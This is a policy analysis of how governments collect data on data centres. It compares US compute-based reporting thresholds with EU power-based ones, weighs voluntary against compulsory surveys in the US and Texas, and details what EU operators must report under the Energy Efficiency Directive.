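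The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in AI calculations, as two operations. It required companies to give the chip's speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise a speed twice as high on that basis. Without the sparsity rule, two owners of the same chips could have reported capacities that differed by a factor of two.

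President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to collect this information, including the location and total computing power of each cluster. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that the defence industry would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them, and it did not cite electricity as a reason.

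The proposal was much narrower than the European rules. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that complying would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It had already run a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Such thresholds age quickly, and BIS said it would update them as the technology advanced.

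The second threshold, for training runs, was sensible. A cluster with a maximum speed of exactly 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, needs 29 days to do 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth of that size could do the same in 290 days. Its owner would have had to report the training run, even though the cluster itself was far below the cluster threshold.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revoking order, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them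 as appropriate. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

### From operations per second to megawatts

The American threshold was in operations per second and the European one is in kilowatts, so comparing them requires a conversion. If each H100 chip performs 10^15 operations per second, reaching the American threshold of 10^20 takes 100,000 chips. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the CPUs, memory and fans. Adding 20% for cooling and other overhead brings this to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 150 megawatts for all 100,000.

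The American proposal's threshold would have been equivalent to 150 megawatts, 300 times the EU's 500 kilowatts. The EU counts only installed IT power, so the ratio falls to about 255 when overhead is excluded from the American figure. A site exactly at the EU threshold could hold about 390 H100s, which is less than half a percent of the capacity at the American threshold.

These results hold only for one chip and one number format. AI chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits. Fewer bits make each number less precise but let the chip do more operations per second. The table repeats the conversion for three generations of Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications without sparsity and the same 20% overhead.

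| Chip and number format | FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 10^20 FLOP/s | Facility power per chip | Facility power in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020), 16-bit | 0.31 × 10^15 | 320,000 | 1.0 kW | 320 MW |
| H100 (2022), 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 1.5 kW | 150 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 1.5 kW | 75 MW |
| B200 (2024), 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 | 2.1 kW | 93 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 | 2.1 kW | 47 MW |
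| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 11,000 | 2.1 kW | 23 MW |

The power needed for the same nominal capacity falls almost fourteenfold from the first row to the last. Part of this drop arises because a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although it does less. In the 16-bit format alone, the power needed still falls by more than two-thirds in two generations.

The American proposal counted integer or floating-point operations "for AI training" but did not specify a number format, and developers have trained large models partly in 8-bit. A cluster of 60,000 H100s has a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit, which is below the proposed reporting threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 in 8-bit, which is above it. Its owner could therefore have argued either way about whether it had to report. A future rule would need to specify the format.

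Estimating a year's computing from energy use adds another uncertainty, because the result also depends on how well the software uses the chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10 gigawatt-hours on H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, and about 22 gigawatt-hours on A100s at the same percentage. It would take about 21 gigawatt-hours on H100s running at 20% while drawing the same power. An authority with only the energy figure could not tell whether a site had older chips or was using newer ones inefficiently.

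Energy is therefore a weak proxy for compute, because a site with a high power figure may not have a very large AI cluster. Power does set an upper limit on compute, so a low figure can rule out such a cluster. For example, the invented site's 10 megawatts of installed IT power could not run a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster with any chip in the table, even in 4-bit.

An authority would avoid most of these problems by asking owners how many chips of each model they have. Owners already have this list, and the authority could use it to calculate capacity in any number format and recalculate it when a threshold changed. It could also check the chip count against the energy report. If the hypothetical site reported 2,000 H100s, these would account for only about 2.6 of its 10 megawatts, and an inspector could ask what the rest was for.

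### Duties on AI developers and chip exporters

The European Union requires total FLOP figures only from developers of AI models. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must document the computing used for training, how long training took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training. Providers that reach this level must notify the Commission within two weeks.

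A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used. This reverses the conversion above and is more reliable when the provider does it, because the provider knows which chips it used and how well its software ran on them. But the figures are for a model and do not include a location. A company can train one model at several sites in different countries, and one site can serve many companies, so the AI Office could not add the models' figures together to find out how much computing a particular data centre did.

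American law also uses training compute, mostly to decide whom a rule covers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It does not require data centres to report their computing.

Export controls deal more directly with the hardware. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import, and providers could get a higher cap if they met security standards and agreed to reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that on 13 March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule that would have required American approval for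 AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the buyer wanted, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. The government would have learned from such licences where chips were going, but not how their owners used them.

No government appears to have adopted a rule in 2026 that makes data centres report FLOP or FLOP/s. In April 2026 the head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second voluntary survey would ask for IT equipment specifications. Depending on the questions, this could produce a list of chips. In June, Maksimov called for training and inference to be reported separately, which seems to be the year's most direct proposal for reporting AI workloads.

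### Reporting training and inference separately

Maksimov's main argument is that knowing the mix of training and inference would help grid planners prepare for a data centre's demand. Training causes sudden power swings, so grid operators need power plants in reserve that can respond quickly. If they schedule too little reserve, a surge could cause blackouts, and if they schedule too much, they waste fuel and money. Inference needs different preparation because its demand rises at the hours when people use it. But an annual percentage would only identify the kind of site, and planners would still need detailed power recordings to model it.

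The second argument is about efficiency. Operators can reduce waste by limiting GPU power during training, and Maksimov thinks separate figures would help researchers find such measures. There is less room for this during inference, because users are waiting for an answer.

Forecasting is perhaps the best reason to report training and inference separately. Demand for inference grows with the number of users, whereas demand for training depends on what a few developers decide to build. McKinsey projects that inference could make up more than half of AI computing by 2030, but Maksimov notes that there is little company data to test this against.

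Analysts now have to guess at much of what determines the energy used by one chatbot query. In 2023 the data scientist Alex de Vries estimated about 3 watt-hours. He assumed older chips at their power limit, exchanges of 1,500 words, and a model that used all of its parameters for every word. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours. It assumed newer chips at about 70% of their peak power, exchanges of about 400 words, and a model that used only some of its parameters at a time. Google's researchers got 0.24 watt-hours for its Gemini model, including idle machines and cooling. For a service with a billion queries a day, 3 watt-hours per query adds up to 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, and 0.3 adds up to 0.11. If the company running the service reported its annual energy use for inference, anyone who knew the number of queries could calculate the average energy per query.

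The first practical objection is that training and inference are hard to define separately. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the model writes many answers, a program or a person scores them, and software uses the scores to adjust the model. Writing the answers takes the same calculations as inference, but the purpose is training. BIS's proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes reinforcement learning, and an energy survey could use the same definition. Its designers would still have to decide how to classify testing finished models and generating artificial text to train the next one.

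Chips switch between training and inference, sometimes within a day. Companies that run their own clusters use scheduling software that records which job used which chips and for how long, so they could divide the chip-hours between the two uses without new meters. Dividing the energy is harder because a chip may draw different amounts of power in each use. If training took 60% of the chip-hours at 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and inference took 40% at 0.8 kilowatts, training would account for 69% of the energy. A survey would have to specify whether companies should report shares of chip-hours or of energy.

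The split is least practical for cloud and colocation operators, who would have to rely on what their customers told them. Europe's difficulties with reporting server capacity suggest that this will not work unless customers are also required to answer. An "unknown" category would at least keep operators from guessing. A survey could also start with companies that train and run models on their own machines, since each of them already has all the information.

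Confidentiality is another objection to reporting. Companies that withhold their full data centre electricity use consider the details proprietary, according to researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The share of computing used for training is more sensitive than the total. A competitor could infer from a sudden rise at one site that a developer had begun work on a large new model, and roughly how large it would be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

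Maksimov's proposal to publish only anonymous totals works well for ordinary data centres, because there are thousands of them, but less well for the largest training clusters, which few companies have. If four companies did nearly all the large-scale training in a country, each could subtract its own share from the national total and learn a good deal about the other three. Grid planners also need figures for individual sites, which combined totals do not contain. The authority would have to give planners these figures in confidence and publish the training share only for the country as a whole, or not at all where too few companies contribute to it.

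## What does compulsion obtain that voluntary reporting does not?

Operators hold most of the figures described so far, and a government can either ask or order them to report those figures. An order might get more operators to report, make their figures easier to compare, or reduce their electricity use. American surveys give a fair idea of how many operators respond and why, but almost everything known about the effect on energy use comes from offices, factories and power plants rather than data centres.

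### Voluntary schemes

Much of what the public knows about data centre electricity use comes from company sustainability reports. Companies decide which figures to include, which operations to count and whether to report the same figures the next year. Most give only a company-wide total, which is of little use to a town council or grid planner even if accurate.

The EU Code of Conduct for data centres, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre since 2008, is more systematic. Participants commit to a list of energy-saving practices, such as keeping hot and cold air apart in the server room, and report their total and IT energy every year. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, member states must encourage sites with at least 1 megawatt of installed IT power to follow these practices, but joining remains voluntary. *Trends in Data Centre Energy Consumption under the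 European Code of Conduct for Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (Avgerinou, Bertoldi and Castellazzi, 2017) reports that the participants' average PUE fell year after year, to 1.64 in 2016. Some of that fall may be real improvement, but the average also drops whenever a more efficient site joins, even if no existing site has changed.

The American ENERGY STAR label selects even more strongly for good performers, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies only buildings that score in the top quarter of their type. The Congressional Research Service reports that nearly 300 data centres have the certificate, and that all but one have more than 10,000 square feet of floor space. Counts of American data centres range from 1,163 to about 5,000, so the label covers between about 6% and 26% of them.

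Governments also run voluntary surveys, usually as pilots. These are the closest voluntary equivalent to a compulsory report, because a public authority chooses the questions and the recipients. They therefore provide the best evidence of what happens when operators can refuse to answer.

### The EIA pilots

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ran its first data centre pilot as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. It selected 50 buildings from CoStar, a commercial property database, and concentrated on those above 50,000 square feet because they were the most likely to be entirely data centres. The Congressional Research Service counts nine respondents. The other operators did not reply or gave incomplete answers, or their buildings did not meet EIA's definition of a data centre.

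EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) reports a response rate of 26%, although nine usable replies from 50 buildings is 18%. The difference could arise if 13 buildings replied and four of the replies were unusable, or if only 35 of the 50 buildings qualified. Either way, the sample was far too small for a national estimate, and EIA still groups data centres with "other" buildings in its published results.

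EIA concluded that it would need both the industry's cooperation and a high-quality "frame", the list from which statisticians draw a sample. A law can partly replace cooperation, but it can't supply the list, because an agency can't send a compulsory form to an operator it doesn't know exists.

The 2018 survey was voluntary for building managers but compulsory for their energy suppliers, and EIA reports that more than 90% of electricity and gas suppliers responded. Compulsion does not fully explain this rate, because utilities already have every customer's consumption in their billing systems, deal with regulators all the time and reveal none of their own secrets by answering.

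EIA launched three more pilots on 25 March 2026, in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with the District of Columbia. It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre in the relevant region. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April that the pilots were voluntary because EIA ran them under a general federal approval for testing questionnaires, which does not allow compulsory questions (EIA (2026)). Abbey wanted the first answers by May and planned to run a second round in at least three more states and finish everything by 30 September.

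EIA does not seem to have published a response rate for either round, and Voltgrid News found no results from the pilots as of 28 November. Even a high response rate would need careful interpretation. If the companies chose which site to describe, many would have picked a good one, and EIA gave each site only some of the questions, to save respondents time. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the pilots reach only a fraction of the country's data centres, which is true but a weak objection to a pilot. Abbey's letter described the pilots as a step towards a compulsory national survey, and testing on 196 companies lets EIA find questions that respondents don't understand before it surveys the whole industry.

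### Three surveys in Texas

Texas offers a more direct comparison because three public bodies there surveyed much the same industry within about a year but put very different pressure on companies to respond.

The Texas Water Development Board sends an annual survey to large water users. State law requires recipients to complete it, but the fine for ignoring it is at most $500, according to KTTZ (2026), and the board leaves prosecution to others, as Texas Public Radio (2026) reported in June. According to Mondaq's *Texas Escalates Data Center Oversight With Attorney General Water-Use Investigation*, only 32% of the 22 data centres surveyed responded in 2023, 28% of 67 in 2024, and nearly 30% of 329 in 2025.

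Lawmakers heard in June 2026 that only 17% had answered the latest survey. By 26 August, the response rate was 30%, or about 100 of 341 facilities, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. Late replies could account for the difference, which the board has not explained.

The 2025 figures also suggest that the board's list of facilities accounted for much of the low response. The board had added 267 facilities that year, and 22.5% of them, about 60, responded. Of the 62 facilities it had surveyed before, nearly 40 responded, or roughly 60%. Previously surveyed sites were almost three times as likely to answer, though both groups faced the same law and the same small fine. Some of the new sites may never have received the survey, or it may have gone to someone who didn't recognise it.

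The Public Utility Commission of Texas surveyed data centres on water and electricity early in 2026. *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 28 companies replied and that less than a third of the state's 341 data centres took part. It is unclear whether they were required to answer. E&E News' *Texas water plan ignores data center surge* calls the survey voluntary, but Governor Greg Abbott later wrote in a letter that data centres which failed to answer had not complied with the state's budget law (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

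On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centre projects waiting to connect to the grid. Projects that failed to comply would be denied a connection, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, halted its study of large new customers the same day and stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

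In September ERCOT surveyed 461 projects. Of these, 247 had requested at least 75 megawatts and 214 between 25 and 75, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. Developers had to attest that their answers were accurate, and ERCOT reported a 95% response rate by 3 December.

| Survey | Whom it went to | Duty to answer | Consequence of silence | Share that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
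| EIA pilot, 2018 | 50 buildings | None | None | 18% or 26% |
| Texas water board, 2025 | 341 data centres | State law | Fine of up to $500, rarely enforced, and loss of some permits | About 30% by August 2026 |
| Texas utility commission, 2026 | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines | Unclear | None at first | Less than a third |
| ERCOT audit, 2026 | 461 projects waiting for a connection | Governor's order | No connection to the grid | 95% |

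The legal duty to report seems to have mattered much less than the consequence of not responding. At a hearing on 19 August, state regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over several of the audit's subjects, such as tax breaks, water, noise and ownership, and would have to rely on voluntary attestations (Holland & Knight (2026)). So the survey with perhaps the weakest legal basis got by far the best response, while one with a clear statutory basis had a response rate of less than a third.

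The threat cannot be credited with the whole gap, however. ERCOT had a complete list, because every project had applied to it. It was also writing to developers, who already had staff answering its technical questions, rather than to the managers of running sites. Other pressure came at the same time. On 21 September Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, and this second pause lasted until mid-November, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 24 September the attorney general announced an investigation of data centres that had ignored the water survey. Nobody can say how many of the 461 would have answered under only one of these pressures, or under none if they had simply been contacted from a good mailing list.

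The 95% also counts returned surveys, which may be incomplete. ERCOT planned a public "report card" on deficient responses, with findings due on 10 December. Much of what developers filed describes plans, whereas an annual energy report consists of meter readings. A developer's good-faith estimate of its water or electricity use in 2029 could be wrong by half.

Refusing a grid connection would be hard to use as a threat to enforce annual reporting, because a project needs its connection approved only once, and after that the grid operator can't very well cut off a working data centre over a late form. Texas may get round this by putting the reporting duty in the connection contract. On 5 November 2026 the utility commission's staff proposed a standard agreement that would require large customers to disclose data on their water and energy use and allow ERCOT and the commission to audit them.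 The proposal was open for comment until 14 December.

### Answering and publishing

ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals. It later asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By 3 December, the developers of six projects had indicated that they might agree, according to KEDT. If ERCOT received answers for 95% of the original 461 projects, those six are 1.4% of about 438.

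The two numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that compulsion works and voluntary reporting doesn't. The 95% is for confidential reporting to an authority under threat, while the 1.4% is for public disclosure with no penalty for refusing. A fair test of compulsion would keep the audience the same, for example by asking half the projects to answer ERCOT voluntarily and in confidence, or by making publication a condition of connecting.

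The circumstances also discouraged developers from agreeing. They had filled in the survey expecting confidentiality, which they would now have to give up. Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, told the utility commission that some were worried about revealing exact locations. ERCOT replaced the coordinates with the county, but Seely ruled out an "à la carte menu", so developers had to agree to release everything requested or nothing. Refusing carries no embarrassment, because the state will not publish a list of those who refused. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had also pledged a moratorium on data centres, and legislators had already filed bills to restrict them. A developer with an ordinary project had little to gain from being one of the first six names in a public database. More may still agree before ERCOT publishes the answers in January.

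The contrast supports the narrower conclusion that operators who will tell a regulator nearly everything will tell the public almost nothing if left to choose. A government that wants site-level figures made public has to write publication into the rule before it collects them. It would then risk getting some vaguer answers, since a developer may commit to less when writing for neighbours and competitors than when writing for ERCOT.

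### Why a partial response misleads

Operators with good figures have more reason to report, so the 30% who respond are usually not typical, which makes the low response rate a bigger problem.

Suppose that 30 of 100 data centres have a PUE of 1.2 and the other 70 have 1.6, which gives a true average of 1.48. If 60% of the efficient sites and 20% of the others answer a voluntary survey, the authority gets 18 replies at 1.2 and 14 at 1.6, which average about 1.38. This understates the true overhead (PUE minus 1) by more than a fifth, and the authority could not detect the error from the 32 replies. If more of the less efficient sites answered the next year, the average would rise even though no site had become less efficient.

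Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Center Boom Spurs Push for Transparency on Water Use* quotes State Representative Brad Buckley complaining that Texas was planning its water supply on the basis of "who the heck wants to respond". The water board fills the gaps in the survey with municipal water sales, earlier records and commercial databases, which its planning director, Temple McKinnon, likened to forensic accounting. This is sensible, but it brings back the kind of estimate the survey was meant to replace.

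Compulsion helps with comparability mainly by keeping the same sites in the data every year. It matters less for getting everyone to use the same definitions, since participants in the EU Code of Conduct all fill in the same form without a law. A compulsory definition can also be a poor one, as the EU's measure of server capacity is for AI sites. But a rule does stop operators from choosing the definition that suits them. Without a rule, the invented site in the earlier examples could advertise a PUE of 1.20 by measuring at the UPS input, but it would have to file 1.30 under a rule that specified category 3.

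Senators have made a related argument for a compulsory national survey. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy the new power they need. A company that breaks this promise is unlikely to report it voluntarily. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senators argue that only compulsory annual reports of hourly, peak and total yearly consumption would show whether the companies keep their promise.

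### Does reporting change energy use?

No study appears to have measured how a reporting duty affects data centres' electricity use. The European duty is too new, and the sector is changing too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison to be useful. The nearest evidence comes from companies required to disclose greenhouse gas emissions and from buildings required to report their energy use.

*The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to state their emissions in their annual reports. After the rule, emissions from the affected companies' industrial plants fell by about 8% relative to those from the plants of a control group of European companies. The affected companies' gross margins did not change significantly.

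All these plants were in the EU's emissions trading system, so their owners already measured emissions, reported them to regulators and paid for them. The plant-level figures were also public, but in a registry that few shareholders would open. The British rule added a company-wide total in a document that investors read. The 8% effect therefore comes from more prominent disclosure, and a confidential survey of data centres would give investors nothing new to react to.

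Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency has required large emitters to report each facility's greenhouse gas emissions, and it publishes the results. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after publication began, apparently because managers could compare their own plants with other companies'. Data centre operators could make similar comparisons only if the authority published figures for individual sites, or at least for narrow groups of similar ones.

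*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that emission rates fell by 7% at power plants under the same programme. It also found that companies with some plants inside the programme and some outside it shifted emissions to those outside. The same could happen with data centres, because a cloud provider can move a computing job between sites with a few commands. A company with buildings on both sides of a reporting threshold could improve its reported figures without saving any electricity. It probably wouldn't move much work for that reason alone, because large sites are cheaper to run, but a study of reporting sites alone would count any shift as a saving.

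Reporting rules for buildings are a closer comparison, because they also cover metered energy at a single address. New York City has required owners of large buildings to report annual energy use since 2010 and publishes the results. *Estimating Energy Savings from Benchmarking Policies in New York City* (Meng, Hsu and Han, 2017) estimated that energy use per square foot was 6% lower after three years than it would otherwise have been, and 14% lower after four. *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Palmer and Walls, 2015), a working paper on similar laws in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, found a reduction of about 3% in the utility bills of office buildings that had to report, compared with those that did not.

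The difference between 3% and 14% is large for policies of the same kind. Part of it may arise because Palmer and Walls measured utility spending, which also depends on prices. Their 3% figure deserves more weight for the early years because they had a comparison group in other cities.

Voluntary programmes can report savings as well. In 2012 the EPA found that 35,000 buildings that tracked their energy use with its free software had cut that use by 7% in three years. But the owners had chosen to track it, and many were probably planning improvements anyway, so the result is weak evidence of how mandatory reporting would affect other owners.

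Offices also have more room to save energy than data centres. An office owner who sees a bad figure can turn down the heating at night or replace the lights. At the invented data centre, with its PUE of 1.30, overhead is only 23% of the electricity. Saving 3% of the total from overhead alone would cut that overhead by 13% and bring the PUE down to about 1.26, which is plausible. Saving 8% would mean cutting overhead by more than a third. Larger savings would have to come from the servers, which belong to tenants in a colocation building, and those tenants may never see the operator's report. Electricity is also one of an operator's largest costs, so most operators have been looking for cheap savings for years.

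Growth in electricity use would soon outweigh any saving that reporting brought about. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projection for 2028 implies that American data centres' electricity use grows by 13 to 27% a year, so a one-off saving of 8% would offset between four and eight months of growth. A saving of a few per cent is still worth having, but the main argument for compulsory reports has to be the information they provide.

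### The case against compulsion

The simplest objection to mandatory reporting is the burden on operators. This objection is weak for a plain energy report, since EIA's estimate for its proposed survey works out at less than nine hours per facility a year, and a sizeable site spends millions of dollars on electricity. It is stronger for data that operators can't read from their existing meters, because installing new equipment or collecting server details from dozens of tenants may take far more than nine hours.

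Duplicate filing is a more serious complaint. A company with sites and projects in Texas could have received four surveys in 2026, from the water board, the utility commission, ERCOT and EIA. More federal reporting may follow. According to 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities. Agencies could agree on common definitions and give each site one identification number, so that an operator could reuse its answers. Sharing those answers between agencies is harder, and some duplication will remain, because EIA plans to collect its data under a confidentiality law that limits their use to statistics.

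The industry also objects to rules aimed at it alone. Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, complained that changes to a House bill on power costs "single out the data center industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). He was talking about who pays for grid upgrades, but the same complaint could be made about reporting. It is unconvincing as an objection to an energy survey, because EIA already surveys manufacturers' energy use and has proposed doing so every year (EIA, 2026). It is more reasonable as an objection to the ERCOT audit, which asked data centres about tax breaks and ownership as well as power. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting one threshold for all large electricity users, but it would lose the questions about IT load and cooling that make a data centre report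 useful.

Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, called the ERCOT survey "very, very intrusive" and warned that it might drive developers to other states, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*. The high response rate doesn't refute him, because it leaves out developers who never applied. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition suggested that Texas agencies could protect trade secrets by combining and anonymising the answers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). That would address most of the industry's concern, but local communities would learn nothing about individual sites nearby.

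A mandatory survey can fail to obtain any data if it is rushed. In 2024, EIA used emergency powers to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines. Mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. EIA stopped the survey and agreed to destroy whatever it had collected, so it ended up with less than the nine responses to its voluntary pilot.

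Some critics of compulsion would rather have governments get the figures from utilities, which already hold the billing data and answered EIA's compulsory survey at a rate above 90%. This may well be the cheapest way to get a national electricity total. But a utility's meter doesn't show IT load or behind-the-meter generation, so an authority still has to get those figures from the operator.

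## What must data centres in the European Union report?

The European Union already requires operators to report much of what a utility's meter doesn't show, including IT energy, water use and reused heat. Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU rewrote ("recast") in September 2023, sets out the general duty to report. The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, from March 2024, lists the figures to report and how to measure them.

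### How the directive and the regulation fit together

A directive binds governments, which then have to pass national laws to carry it out. Article 12 requires each member state to make owners and operators of data centres publish information every year, including energy consumption, temperature settings, water use, reused heat and renewable energy, but not trade secrets. It also requires the Commission to run a European database that makes only combined figures public.

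The European Commission's delegated regulation requires the operator of each site at or above the 500-kilowatt threshold, not the owner, to send the figures to the database. A delegated regulation applies directly to companies, and the Commission can write one where a directive gives it the power to fill in details, as Article 33 of this directive does.

An operator has two overlapping but poorly aligned duties: disclosure under its country's law and reporting under the regulation. Under the regulation's preamble, operators are expected to "make public and communicate" the same information, but Article 5 requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. An operator that regards its electricity use as a trade secret can use the directive's exemption to avoid publishing the figure, but must still send it to the database.

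### What a filing contains

The first part of a filing identifies the site. The operator gives the data centre's name, the owner's and operator's contact details, the municipality, and the month the site opened. The operator also states whether the site is an enterprise, colocation or "co-hosting" data centre. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator supplies the servers as well as the building and gives customers access to them, so this type is the closest of the three to a cloud data centre.

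The operator then describes the site's redundancy, which is how much spare power and cooling equipment it has. "N+1" means one unit more than the site needs, and "2N" means a complete second set. Redundancy helps explain the efficiency figures, because spare equipment that runs at part load wastes some energy.

The second part is mostly annual measurements. The table gives values for the main ones at the invented data centre from the earlier examples, which has a steady IT load of 6 megawatts.

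| Figure | What the operator counts | Invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Rated power of all computing equipment, averaged over the year if it changed | 10,000 kW |
| Total energy | Every supply that enters the site, with backup generators also shown separately | 68,328 MWh |
| IT energy | Energy at the UPS | 54,312 MWh |
| Water | All water that enters, with drinking water also shown separately | 100,000 m³ |
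| Reused heat | Heat handed over to a user outside the site | 13,666 MWh |
| Renewable energy | Certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation | 51,000 MWh |

The operator also reports the floor area of the whole site and of its computer rooms, the refrigerants it uses, the temperature of its waste heat, and any battery capacity it offered to the grid. It reports the temperature setting for the air entering its servers, since a site that lets them run warmer needs less cooling. It also reports "cooling degree days", which measure how far and how often outdoor temperatures were above 21°C, so readers can allow for the climate. The filing ends with the server, storage and traffic indicators, which give little information about AI computing.

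Four ratios follow from these entries:

- PUE: 68,328 ÷ 54,312 = 1.26
- WUE: 100,000 ÷ 54,312 = 1.84 cubic metres per megawatt-hour
- ERF: 13,666 ÷ 68,328 = 0.20
- REF: 51,000 ÷ 68,328 = 0.75

The water figure was 1.90 in the earlier example, which used the IT energy at the server inlets instead of at the UPS.

The renewable total excludes power bought through a power purchase agreement if the seller sold the guarantees of origin, the EU's renewable certificates, to someone else. Suppose the site buys 30,000 megawatt-hours from a wind farm under such an agreement, generates 1,000 with its own solar panels, and buys guarantees of origin for another 20,000. The wind farm also receives guarantees of origin for the power it sells to the site. If it sold 10,000 of those to another company, the operator would have to subtract them, and its REF would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Without this rule, two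 companies could claim the same wind power.

### The route and the deadline

The directive set 15 May 2024 as the first deadline, but the regulation only appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 May. The regulation therefore gave operators until 15 September 2024 to file their first reports and set 15 May as the deadline for every later year. Each report covers the previous calendar year. If a site has run for less than a year, its operator reports on the months it was open and specifies which months those were.

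An operator files through its country's own reporting scheme if there is one. Otherwise it enters the figures directly in the European database, through a web form or a software connection. National authorities can see every filing from their territory in both cases. A national scheme also lets them check the figures before passing them on and add their own questions.

### What the first rounds produced

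The first reports, due in September 2024, covered 2023, and the second, due in May 2025, covered 2024. The research institutes AIT and Borderstep and the consultancy EY analysed the 2023 data in a report that the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission also shows the combined figures on an online dashboard.

Many first-round filings may have had large gaps. The regulation let operators omit any or all of their energy, water, heat and renewable energy figures from the first filing if they could not collect them for technical reasons and explained why. The averages from that round are based on the sites that had the right meters, which were probably better run than the others.

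The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), from March 2026, proposes fixes for further problems with the reporting. It calls for automatic checks in the database, with warnings to help users avoid errors the Commission had already identified. National schemes would run the same checks. The draft also drops the data traffic indicators, which parts of the industry had found hard to report, and sets a date by which each government must confirm that its country's reporting is complete.

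The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would tighten several definitions. For a server room in an office block, the 2024 rules count only the data centre's share of the building's floor area and water use. They don't set the same limit for energy, so some operators could have reported the whole building's electricity use. The annexes would extend the limit to energy. They would also require operators to name any certification scheme under which an outside party checks their data. Certification would remain optional, so the database would still depend largely on what operators choose to enter.

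The published averages also need careful reading because the Commission weights each site by its total energy use. If the invented site, with its PUE of 1.26, were grouped with a small one that used 4,000 megawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.90, the plain average would be 1.58 and the weighted average 1.29. The weighted average describes how efficiently the sector uses most of its electricity, so it can look good even if most buildings are inefficient.

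The March draft gives 1.6 as a current estimate of Europe's average PUE. It calculates that lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 would cut its electricity use by 25%, which is right if the IT load stays the same. But 1.6 should not be compared with the database's weighted averages, since a simple average over the same sites could be much higher than a weighted one.

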